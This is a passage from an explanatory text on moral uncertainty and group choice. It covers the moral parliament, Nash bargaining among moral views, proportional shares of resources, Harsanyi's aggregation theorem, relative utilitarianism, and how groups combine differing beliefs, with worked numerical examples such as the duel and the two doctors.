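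This reply is convincing as a defence of treating moral doubt like factual doubt. But moral theories raise a further difficulty, because their stakes depend on an exchange rate. Before the bacteria project can win, the grant-maker needs reason to think its advantage is a million times as large as Disease's advantage on the ordinary views. A large number of bacteria doesn't establish this, since the bacterial view could value each one very little. If the exchange rate is well supported and the stakes are finite, accepting fanaticism at least gives the grant-maker an answer. It doesn't help Doug, whose options have no expected scores he can compare.

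## Bargaining among value systems in one mind

Doug's absolutist view could decide everything because expected choiceworthiness adds that view's infinite score to the scores of his other views. We could instead limit each view's influence from the start. One way is to imagine delegates who represent the views and negotiate over what Doug should do, and to give more power to delegates whose views he finds more credible.

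### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Delegates for a theory with low credence can win on the issues that matter most to them by giving way on others. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on risks to humanity's survival.

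Under ordinary majority voting, a party with 51 of 100 seats would never have to bargain. Bostrom's solution is to imagine that the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates wrongly believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a large party then has a reason to offer the others a compromise.

Newberry and Ord apply this parliament to Kira's dinner. The human-welfare party has 40 of the 100 seats and wants the pork pie. The other 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie, and 10 of them also strongly oppose the clams. Nobody strongly opposes the lentil curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to agree on it. They admit that this is only a reasonable guess, because the example doesn't include the strength of each view's preferences.

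The decision also depends on the parliament's rules. Newberry and Ord point out that some rules reproduce older methods. If the largest party decides everything, Kira is following My Favourite Theory. If delegates approve every option they consider permissible and can't make deals, she is following My Favourite Option. If they score the options on a common scale and add the scores, she is maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

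The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built software, the Moral Parliament Tool, that uses this idea to divide money among charitable projects. Users enter their credences in different worldviews and choose a decision procedure. A supplement, *Metanormative Methods*, distinguishes procedures in which delegates vote from those in which they bargain.

### The Nash solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the proposal precise by leaving out the voting and using a formula from bargaining theory, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. It requires a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. For each option, we calculate how much each view gains over the disagreement point, raise that gain to the power of the person's credence in the view, and multiply the results:

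*N*(*A*) = (*u*₁(*A*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(*A*) − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × … × (*uₙ*(*A*) − *dₙ*)^*pₙ*

Here *u*₁(*A*) is the score of option *A* on the first view, *d*₁ is that view's score at the disagreement point, and *p*₁ is the credence in it. The winner is the option with the highest product among those that score no lower than the disagreement point on any view. Lotteries between options also count as options.

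Suppose the grant-maker has a credence of 0.9 in the all-species view and 0.1 in the humans-only view. We can set the disagreement point at the lowest score among Cash, Leaflets and Disease on each view, which is 10 on the all-species view and 0 on the humans-only view. Leaflets then has a product of 10^0.9 × 0^0.1 = 0, because it offers no gain on the humans-only view. Cash also has a product of 0, because it offers no gain on the all-species view. Disease has a product of 5^0.9 × 9^0.1, or about 5.3.

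A lottery between Leaflets and Disease does better still. If Leaflets wins with probability *q* and Disease wins otherwise, the gains are 5 + 5*q* on the all-species view and 9 − 9*q* on the humans-only view. The product is highest, at about 7.7, when *q* is 0.8 and the gains are 9 and 1.8. The solution is therefore an 80% chance of funding Leaflets and a 20% chance of funding Disease. On the same scores, maximizing expected choiceworthiness would mean funding Leaflets with certainty.

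The Nash solution needs no common unit. If we multiply every humans-only score by 100, including the one at the disagreement point, every product grows by the same factor (100^0.1, or about 1.6), so the same option wins. Adding a constant to all of a view's scores also makes no difference, because the formula uses only gains. The result doesn't depend on how we count theories either. If we split the all-species view into two versions that agree about this choice, each with a credence of 0.45, each option's product stays the same.

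### Choosing the disagreement point

In a wage negotiation, the disagreement point might be a strike. Moral theories can't go on strike, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the disagreement point as something to choose, and list several candidates. The choice makes a large difference to the grant-maker:

| Disagreement point | All-species score | Humans-only score | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each view's worst score, leaving out options that the Pareto principle rejects | 10 | 0 | 80% Leaflets, 20% Disease |
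| Each view's worst score, including the migraine research | −50 | 0 | Disease |
| A lottery in which each view's chance of choosing equals its credence | 19 | 1 | 88% Leaflets, 12% Disease |

With the second disagreement point, an application that nobody should fund changes the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to leave such options out when setting the point.

The first disagreement point causes trouble if the grant-maker refuses to use a lottery. Leaflets and Cash both have a product of zero, so Disease wins unless the grant-maker is certain of one view. A one-in-a-million credence in a humans-only view could therefore block Leaflets.

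The disagreement point can let a very improbable view determine the outcome. Suppose a view with a credence of 0.99 scores option A at 1, option B at 0 and disagreement at −1,000. A view with a credence of 0.01 scores B at 1, and both A and disagreement at 0. The Nash solution is B, because disagreement is so bad on the more credible view that its delegate has a very weak bargaining position. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining resists fanaticism better than expected choiceworthiness does, but is not immune to it.

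### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also test the method on Jenny, who has to make two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, which score the four combinations as follows:

| | Total utilitarianism | Common sense |
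|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the delegates bargain over each choice separately, neither has anything to offer the other, and the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin each time. The expected score is then 0 on both views. If they bargain over both choices together, each gives way on the issue that matters less to them. Jenny lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, which scores 9 on both views.

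Jenny should clearly consider the two choices together, but nobody can bargain over every choice they will face. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a usable method should give roughly the same answer whether we look at a few choices or many. Expected choiceworthiness with a fixed exchange rate meets this condition, as long as the views treat the choices as separate issues.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) replies that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can decide on both matters at once, so she should choose the compromise. She can't settle on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so she doesn't have to consider one. This approach is less arbitrary than choosing a scale for each case, but two people with the same credences and the same future could get different advice because one of them is better at planning.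 The approach also doesn't help if Jenny learns about the $1 million only after tossing the first coin.

### Splitting a budget or tossing a coin

Many donors who are unsure about morality want to divide their money between causes. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, James is choosing between poverty and animal welfare projects. If each extra dollar does as much good as the last, he can maximize expected choiceworthiness only by giving everything to one cause, unless the two tie. If the disagreement point is each view's worst score, the Nash solution is to divide the money in proportion to his credences.

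However, the Nash solution ranks tossing a weighted coin equal to splitting the money. If James has a credence of 0.7 in the view that favours poverty, he can give 70% of the money to poverty or take a 70% chance of giving it all. Both plans have the same expected score on each view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss the coin. The method hedges between moral views but not against bad luck, so an option that could turn out very well or very badly on every view ranks equal to a safe option with the same expected scores.

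The method also breaks the independence condition, even though it requires every delegate's view to meet that condition. If giving everything to poverty and giving everything to animals are equally good, independence implies that a lottery between them is no better than either. Under the Nash solution, the lottery can be better than both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an objection in itself, because any real alternative to expected choiceworthiness must break one of the conditions of expected utility theory.

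In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of expected choiceworthiness that normalises the views' scores. In the version published in 2024, they call it an open question whether bargaining or expected choiceworthiness is better.

### Giving each view a share of the money

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* starts from proportional division. Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.6 in a view that favours global health charities and 0.4 in a view that favours helping future generations. Lloyd thinks the donor should divide their donations 60 to 40.

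The Nash solution doesn't always give this result. Suppose the health view's utility is the square root of the share health charities receive, while the other view values every dollar equally. Health charities then get about 50% if the disagreement point is a lottery over which view decides, and about 43% if it is each view's worst score. Lloyd sees no reason why a moral view should get less money for being more cautious about gambles. This is convincing if the square root represents caution. But the square root might mean that the first dollars given to health do the most good, which would be a reason to spend some later dollars elsewhere.

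In Lloyd's theory, each delegate owns a share of the person's money and working time equal to the person's credence in that delegate's view. Delegates can spend their shares as they like or trade with one another. Suppose the donor has equal credence in the two views and receives $100 this year and $100 next year. This year's money can go to health or education, and next year's to education or climate. On the health view, a dollar is worth 10 if spent on health, 2 on education and 1 on climate. On the future generations view, the values are 1, 2 and 10. If each delegate spends their half separately, the total is worth 750 on each view. If they agree to spend everything on health this year and everything on climate next year, it is worth 1,100 on each.

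The donor may lose confidence in the future generations view before the second year. Lloyd says the donor should then do what the delegates would have agreed to if the donor had always held the new credences. The delegate who gave way in the first year might never get anything in return. Lloyd accepts this because people shouldn't have to follow views they no longer find credible, but few real traders would agree to such terms.

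Lloyd also replaces the Nash formula with a procedure that doesn't require utilities. Each delegate first accepts only their favourite deal, then gradually accepts deals they like less, until everyone accepts the same one. If three delegates rank the deals XYZ, ZYX and YXZ from best to worst, they agree on Y once each accepts their top two. The method can therefore include views that don't meet the conditions for a utility function.

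Lloyd gives another reason not to treat moral doubt like doubt about facts. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect good and bad luck to even out, so maximizing expected winnings is very likely to do best in the long run. Moral mistakes don't even out this way. If animals' welfare has no value, every grant to help animals achieves nothing. But the case for maximizing expected utility doesn't rest only on repeated bets, because the four conditions also apply to a choice that someone faces once.

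### When delegates make a deal

Kaczmarek and colleagues combine Lloyd's shares with the Nash formula. The disagreement point is what happens if each delegate spends their own share on their favourite project. Credences set the size of each share, so the formula doesn't need them as exponents.

Their example is a donor with equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. The donor can pay for fertility treatment, contraception or bed nets against malaria. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions of the money that go to each, the scores are:

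- Total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*
- Anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

Each delegate controls half of the money. Whatever the other delegate does, spending that half on their own favourite project adds 5 points on their view, while spending it on bed nets would add only 1.5. If both choose their favourites, the effects cancel out and both views score 0. If they agree to spend everything on bed nets, both score 3. This agreement is the Nash solution because the product of the two views' gains is 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)², where *m* is the share of the money spent on bed nets and *f* and *c* are the shares spent on the two favourites. The product is highest when *m* is 1.

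The deal depends on the donor's credences. If the donor had a credence of 0.7 in total utilitarianism, the scores without a deal would be 4 on that view and −4 on anti-natalism. The total utilitarian delegate would then refuse to spend everything on bed nets, because that scores only 3 on total utilitarianism. The Nash solution is to spend about 34% on fertility treatment and 66% on bed nets, which raises the scores to about 5.4 on total utilitarianism and −1.4 on anti-natalism.

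Some choices don't involve anything that delegates can divide. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' Mining Safari case, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. You can save all the animals in one shaft by blocking it, but everything in the other will drown. If you block neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries will survive. If you partly block both, all the animals will die. You have equal credence in Peter Singer's view, on which every animal's life counts equally here, and Shelly Kagan's view, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. The paper gives these scores:

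| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks in proportion to your credences would kill every animal. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead use a lottery in which each delegate's chance of deciding equals your credence in their view. Without a deal, Singer's delegate would block shaft B if chosen, and Kagan's would block shaft A, so the expected scores are 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Both delegates do better by agreeing to block neither shaft.

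The scores for blocking neither should be 18 and 9, given how many animals survive. The delegates make the same deal with either pair of scores, but the correction changes which option has the highest expected choiceworthiness. If a giraffe's life is worth the same on both views, blocking B wins by 12.5 to 12 on the printed scores, and blocking neither wins by 13.5 to 12.5 on the corrected ones.

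Sometimes the delegates can't make a deal. Suppose you could save two people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man in front of it, and you have a credence of 0.1 in a view that requires this and 0.9 in one that forbids it. With lottery tickets, there would be a 10% chance that you should push him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so they offer a second version, in which you do whatever the lottery would most likely select. When there is no deal, this amounts to My Favourite Option, which ignores how much is at stake.

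### Extreme and demanding views

Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that their method avoids fanaticism because multiplying a view's scores by any positive number doesn't change the solution. Suppose a donor has a one-in-a-million credence in a religion according to which saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life. If the delegates make no deal, the religion gets a millionth of the donations, however high the stakes would be if it were true.

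Proportional shares also make morality less demanding. Under expected choiceworthiness, someone with a credence of 0.1 in Singer's demanding view of charity could be required to give. Plant estimates in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) that under internal bargaining the same person would give away roughly 10% of their resources, or a little more.

But this conflicts with the Pareto principle. Suppose giving money away and spending it on a car are equally acceptable on the common-sense view. Kaczmarek and colleagues say the person may either give all the money away, or give away only the fraction matching their credence in Singer's view and spend the rest on the car, because the common-sense delegate gains nothing from a deal. Yet giving it all away is better on Singer's view and no worse on the common-sense one, so the stronger form of the Pareto principle requires it, just as it requires Jane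 to order the risotto. Kaczmarek and colleagues use a formula that Nash derived partly from this form of the principle.

### When no one is bargaining

People in a real negotiation accept a deal because they prefer it to what would happen otherwise, but the delegates' threats in the parliament are imaginary. Bostrom's small parties have influence only because the other delegates expect a lottery. The person using the parliament to decide knows that the lottery will never take place, and needs some other reason to make the concessions. Plant admits that we can adjust the metaphor to get different outcomes, and thinks each adjustment would need a rationale.

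Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would choose whichever disagreement point gives satisfactory results, but then the bargaining doesn't explain why they are satisfactory. Lloyd, like Kaczmarek and colleagues, justifies the disagreement point on the grounds that each delegate is entitled to a fair share. But theories have no interests and cannot own anything, so this is open to Sepielli's objection that we owe fairness to people, not to theories.

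The delegates also have no doubts, unlike the person they represent, which makes it hard to explain why anyone should study ethics. Plant notes that if one delegate expects to lose credence from further study and another expects to gain, they will disagree about whether it is worthwhile. Lloyd responds with an example in which an infallible oracle can tell the person which of two views is true. Without the oracle, the delegates would agree on a compromise worth 900 on both views. Each delegate is certain that the oracle would endorse their own view and that their favourite option, worth 1,000, would follow, so both would give up as much as 100 in value to consult it. A person who maximizes expected choiceworthiness would give up the same amount, but for a better reason, because the delegates agree only because each is sure of winning, while the person knows that one of them is wrong.

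We could defend the formula without the metaphor of delegates, by asking which conditions a method for handling moral doubt should meet. Nash proved that his original solution, which gives every party the same exponent, is the only one that meets four conditions. One is the stronger form of the Pareto principle, which rules out spending any of the money on the car. The other three are that rescaling a party's utilities doesn't change which option is chosen, that parties in identical positions get equal utilities, and that removing an option that would not have won doesn't change the result.

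The condition about rescaling is the hardest to accept for anyone who thinks moral views can have a common unit. Lloyd considers a person who moves their credence from one view to another that is identical except that everything matters a hundred times as much. On both Lloyd's theory and the Nash solution, this makes no difference to what the person should do. Lloyd defends this result by denying that we can ever compare the stakes on different moral views. If Lloyd is right, the larger version doesn't differ from the original. But if a grant-maker has good reason to think that curing a person matters equally on the all-species and humans-only views, bargaining makes no use of that information.

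## Combining several people's utility functions

Unlike the imaginary delegates in a moral parliament, two trustees who share a fund are real people, and each has a claim to be heard even if the other finds their arguments weak. Suppose one trustee is certain that all species count, the other is certain that only humans do, and they have to choose together between Cash, Leaflets and Disease.

### What rankings alone can't settle

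In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a few modest conditions. The rule has to produce a complete and transitive ranking for the group, whatever rankings its members have. It also has to obey the Pareto principle and meet two further conditions:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks A against B depends only on how each member ranks A against B.
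- No dictator: no member's preferences automatically become the group's.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle, as it would if Ursula's three theories were voters. The Borda rule breaks the independence condition, which is why the migraine research could change the rule's choice between the other applications.

Arrow's theorem assumes that the group uses only people's rankings, which leave out how strongly they prefer one option to another. Brandl (2020) gives an example in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*. Suppose one person rates two projects at 1 and 0, a second person rates them at 0 and 1, and both give the same rating to a compromise. The compromise seems the best choice if that rating is 0.99 and the worst if it is 0.01. But each person ranks the three projects in the same order in both cases, so under the independence condition the group's ranking must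 also be the same in both.

Utility functions contain the missing information about how much people prefer one option to another. However, as Ann and Ben's choice of holiday showed, adding two people's utilities makes sense only if those utilities have a common unit.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that some kind of adding is nevertheless unavoidable. Suppose each member's preferences and the group's preferences all meet the four conditions of expected utility theory, and the group obeys the stronger form of the Pareto principle when it compares gambles. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, with positive weights:

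*U*(*x*) = *a*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *aₙUₙ*(*x*) + *b*

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example about fruit to show why people's utilities are added, even though none of the assumptions is about addition. The numbers below are ours. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. An apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann, and a strawberry has a utility of 0.8 for Bob. The group's score is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. Let *v* be the group's score if Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and *w* its score if Bob gets the banana and Ann the coconut.

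1. Suppose Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), so by the Pareto principle the group is indifferent too. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob therefore score 0.6*v*.
2. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann score 0.8*w*.
3. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives only Ann her fruit and tails gives only Bob his, with a coconut for the other person. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so the group must be indifferent between them.
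4. The first toss is worth half the group's score for an apple and a strawberry together. The second is worth half of 0.6*v* + 0.8*w*. An apple and a strawberry together must therefore score 0.6*v* + 0.8*w*, which is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

The last step assumes that the group values a coin toss at the average of its two results. The economist Peter Diamond rejected this in 1967. Suppose two people with equal weight want the same indivisible prize. Tossing a coin for it and giving it to the first person have the same total utility, but Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. As Mongin and Pivato report in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Harsanyi replied that groups should meet ordinary standards of rationality. Amartya Sen answered that this begs the question of what those standards are.

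Sen also rejected Harsanyi's belief that the theorem proves utilitarianism. The utilities represent preferences among gambles and need not measure how well off people are. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, utility is the square root of wellbeing. Two people with 5 units of wellbeing each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of about 3.2. Total wellbeing is the same in both cases, but the group prefers the equal distribution. Sen's objection matters less to the trustees, who want to combine their judgements about grants, not add up their own wellbeing.

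### The missing weights

Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the weights. If the all-species trustee has a weight of *w* and the humans-only trustee has the remaining 1 − *w*, the applications score:

- Cash: 10*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10
- Leaflets: 20*w* + 0(1 − *w*) = 20*w*
- Disease: 15*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 + 6*w*

Cash wins if *w* is below 1/6, Leaflets wins if it is above 9/14 (about 0.64), and Disease wins in between. The trustees can therefore accept the theorem and still disagree about which application to fund. The problem is general. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that every outcome the Pareto principle allows has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights.

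The theorem does require a group to use the same weights in all its decisions. Suppose the trustees face the same three applications two years in a row, and the scores for the two years add up. In the first year they use a low *w* and fund Cash. In the second they use a high *w* and fund Leaflets, perhaps because it seems fair to take turns. They end up with 10 + 20 = 30 points on the all-species view and 10 + 0 = 10 on the humans-only view. Funding Disease twice would have given them 30 and 18, which is just as good on the first view and better on the second.

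A group can't avoid the problem by relaxing the Pareto principle a little. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a group violates the principle only slightly, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum of its members' utility functions.

Impartiality is one natural source of weights. We could treat two outcomes as equally good if they differ only in which person has which level of wellbeing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that adding this principle to Harsanyi's assumptions puts everyone's utilities on the same scale with equal weights. But the principle requires comparing wellbeing between people, and it doesn't settle the trustees' dispute. They disagree about how much animals' welfare counts, and exchanging their own levels of wellbeing wouldn't change that.

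Harsanyi also proposed asking what an observer would choose if they had an equal chance of becoming each member of the group and taking on that member's preferences. The observer would have to compare getting Leaflets as the first trustee with getting Cash as the second, which is the original problem again. Mongin and Pivato raise two further objections. First, ignoring all of one's own preferences is like giving up one's identity, so it is unclear who is making the judgement. Second, the observer needs an attitude to risk, and observers may differ in theirs.

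In 1955 Harsanyi accepted that each observer would choose their own weights. He later proposed rescaling everyone's utilities to make the weights equal. Mongin and Pivato point out that nothing in the theorem justifies this, because any set of positive weights can be made equal by rescaling the utilities.

### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. This is Lockhart's range normalisation applied to people. Under this rule, the two trustees would fund Disease, just as a single grant-maker with equal credence in both views would.

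In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens derived this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They mainly changed the independence condition, so that the strength of people's preferences could affect the group's ranking. The trustees are people and can reasonably ask for an equal say, so Sepielli's complaint that we owe fairness to people and not to theories doesn't apply here.

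Scaling also prevents a crude form of cheating, in which someone reports enormous numbers to dominate the decision (*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, 2019).

But the rule's result depends on which options are available, as it does for moral theories. Adding the migraine research to the list again makes Cash win. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow had already noticed this sensitivity to options that nobody should choose. The paper proposes a measure that sets each person's scale using only the options the Pareto principle allows, but this repair has the same weakness here as it does for moral theories.

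The longer list also makes subtler lies worthwhile. The all-species trustee could pretend to find Cash as bad as the migraine research. Cash's total would then fall from about 1.86 to 1, and Disease, which this trustee prefers to Cash, would win with about 1.83.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that 0-to-1 scaling is unfair but is also the only way to compare different people's preferences. If both claims are right, preference satisfaction is a poor account of wellbeing. Weintraub replies in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Hausman has not shown it to be the only way. To see why the scaling might seem unfair, suppose a proposed road would destroy one person's home and slightly improve another's view. If these are the only two residents and the only choice is whether to build, the two options tie under this rule. Anyone who finds this unfair must believe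 that we can compare the two people's stakes, at least roughly, and a group that can do so has a better basis for weighting people's utilities than the range of each person's utilities.

### Leaving out malicious preferences

Any positive weights can lead to terrible results if enough people have cruel preferences. Suppose 1,000 spectators each prefer watching a prisoner suffer over an ordinary evening, by only 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale. With equal weights, their combined gain is 10, but the prisoner can lose at most 1.

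Harsanyi responded by excluding preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so it gives us no reason to help anyone satisfy their ill will. The spectators would still be full members of the community, and their other preferences would count as much as anyone's.

Many people welcome the result, but the theorem combines whatever preferences people have. Excluding these preferences requires a separate moral judgement about which ones are malicious, and people with opposed values would often disagree about that. The all-species trustee might think indifference to animals' suffering is a form of cruelty, and the humans-only trustee would reject the accusation.

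Harsanyi's exclusion of spiteful preferences can also conflict with the Pareto principle. If a spiteful man wants a dead rival's portrait destroyed and nobody else cares, the principle favours destroying it, but the group is indifferent once his preference is excluded. A defender of Harsanyi can apply the principle only to the remaining preferences, but then it is no longer based on what people actually want.

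Harsanyi later suggested a broader exclusion of all preferences about how other people fare, whether kind or cruel. This avoids having to identify malice. But most serious value disagreements are about how others should fare. If we also exclude preferences about animals, we exclude both trustees' views and the group has nothing to combine.

### When people also disagree about the facts

So far, everyone in the group has agreed on the probabilities. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004), two gentlemen are considering a duel to the death. Each gives winning a utility of 1, losing −5 and not fighting 0. Each is also 85% sure that he would win, so the duel's expected utility for each of them is:

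0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10

Both men want to fight, so the Pareto principle implies that the group should prefer the duel. But the first man wants to fight only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and the second only if the first man's chance is below 1/6. No single probability would make both want the duel. If the two men's utilities are weighted equally, the group's average utility is −2 whoever wins, so not fighting is better whatever the probabilities.

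The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity", because people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which Mongin wrote in 1997 and published in 2015, gives the example of a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens want to end the old way of life and expect the bridge to do so by bringing in many foreign goods and ideas. The others want to preserve it and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks their unanimity gives an international organisation no reason to pay for it.

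The citizens agree about the bridge but disagree about values. If the bridge were certain to transform the country, the two groups would want opposite things. Mongin concludes that the organisation needs a reason other than their agreement for its decision, not that it should refuse to build the bridge.

### Why the group can't respect every agreement

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that the problem extends beyond odd examples. Their proof used a version of Arrow's independence condition, which Mongin's 1995 proof did not need. Mongin and Pivato state the result for two people who agree about at least one pair of options. If both people and the group maximise expected utility, and the group obeys the stronger Pareto principle, then the two people must have either the same utilities or the same beliefs.

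The duel shows why. If the Pareto principle applied to every plan, the group's score for a plan would be a weighted sum of the two men's expected utilities, each calculated with that man's own probabilities. With equal weights, the first man's utilities would therefore count 0.85 and the second's 0.15 in the situation where the first man is the better shot, and the reverse where the second man is. The group would rank the same outcomes differently depending on who was the better shot, so no single utility function could represent its values. To avoid this while keeping a weaker form of the principle, the group would have to give one man no weight.

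Requiring less rationality of the group doesn't help much. Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility remains even if we replace a central condition of expected utility theory with the much weaker requirement that the group prefer a plan that turns out better whatever the facts are.

Another response is to respect people's agreement about outcomes but not about gambles, because their values may deserve deference but their factual beliefs can be wrong. The group would then use the best available probabilities. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse object that an outcome on one description is a gamble on a more detailed one. Winning the duel, for example, could lead to admiration or to prison. If the group keeps describing the outcomes in more detail, its preference between two options might keep reversing. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a sharp line between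 outcomes and gambles, but it doesn't make the duelists' agreement any more persuasive.

### Averaging beliefs as well as values

Gilboa and colleagues keep the Pareto principle only for options whose outcomes have the same probabilities according to everyone. They prove that the group's utilities must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted average of their probabilities. With equal weights, the group gives each gentleman a 50% chance of winning and prefers that they not duel. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel by citing the men's agreement, not that this forbids them to fight.

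Mongin and Pivato give a counterexample, which we can recast as a choice between two vaccines. Two doctors with the same values have to treat an infection. Both initially think there is a 49% chance that it's strain 1, 2% that it's strain 2 and 49% that it's strain 3. Vaccine G works against strains 1 and 3, and vaccine H works only against strain 2. The first doctor then learns that it isn't strain 3, and the second learns that it isn't strain 1.

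Each doctor now thinks that G has a 96% chance of working. Because they agree on this number, the restricted Pareto principle requires the group to choose G. But their combined evidence shows that the infection is strain 2, so only H will work. The doctors would discover this if they talked, which is a good reason for groups to share evidence before combining opinions.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, raises a different problem, about how groups learn. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the first gentleman still gives winning a utility of 1 and losing −5, while the second gives winning 1 and losing 0. The second man may also have a superior weapon:

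| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man has superior weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The first man wins only if he is stronger and the weapons are equal. The group's averaged probability that he wins is 0.5, and its average utility is 0.5 if he wins and −2 if he loses, so a duel is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.75. Everyone then learns that the second man has no superior weapon. If the group updates its averaged probabilities by Bayes' rule, the first man's chance of winning becomes 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83%, and the duel is worth about 0.08. If each man updates first and the group then averages their new probabilities, the chance is 72% and the duel is worth −0.19. The group's decision therefore depends on whether it averages the probabilities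 before or after learning about the weapon.

Dietrich solves this by averaging utilities in the ordinary way but taking a geometric average of beliefs. For two people with equal weight, we multiply their probabilities for each possibility, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The order of averaging and updating no longer matters, because Bayes' rule only removes the possibilities that the news rules out and rescales the rest. The duel is worth about −0.74 before the news and 0.01 after it, whichever step comes first.

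Geometric averaging also works for the two doctors. Each has ruled out one strain, so the group's probability is zero for strains 1 and 3 and 100% for strain 2. But if any member mistakenly gives a possibility a probability of zero, the group must do so too, and no later evidence can correct it. Dietrich also acknowledges that ordinary averaging is less sensitive to how finely we divide up the possibilities.

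Dietrich restricts the Pareto principle further than Gilboa and colleagues do, because people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Suppose everyone is sure that Brexit would harm the British economy. Some believe that the government's advisers said so and were telling the truth, while others believe that the advisers denied it and were mistaken. Dietrich therefore applies the principle only when people have the same beliefs about everything. This rules out all spurious unanimity, but few real groups would meet the condition.

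Unlike these methods, Brandl's determines how much weight each person should have. It averages everyone's beliefs equally and adds their utilities on a 0-to-1 scale. In the original duel, winning has a utility of 1 on this scale, losing 0 and not fighting 5/6. The two people's utilities add up to 1 if they fight, whoever wins, and to about 1.67 if they don't. Brandl derives this method from six conditions, including equal treatment of all members and a weaker version of Arrow's independence condition. But it has the weaknesses of the two methods it combines. An extreme option can still change people's weights, and the two doctors would still choose the wrong vaccine.

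### Beliefs without exact probabilities

Many people can't give an exact probability for the effects of a policy. They might say only that its chance of success is between 50% and 70%. On a common model, such a person considers one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high for every probability in the range. If neither option meets this condition, they reserve judgement.

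According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026), earlier work by Danan and colleagues found that vaguer beliefs can make it easier to respect everyone's preferences. If people's values are diverse enough, a group that obeys the Pareto principle can give everyone a positive weight if at least one probability lies in everyone's range. If none does, the group has to ignore someone.

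Nakamura considers people who find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. Even if there is a probability that everyone accepts, the group must ignore someone unless there is also one that everyone considers most plausible. Suppose two trustees both accept anything from 50% to 70%, but one thinks 60% most plausible and the other 61%. One of them would then get a weight of zero.

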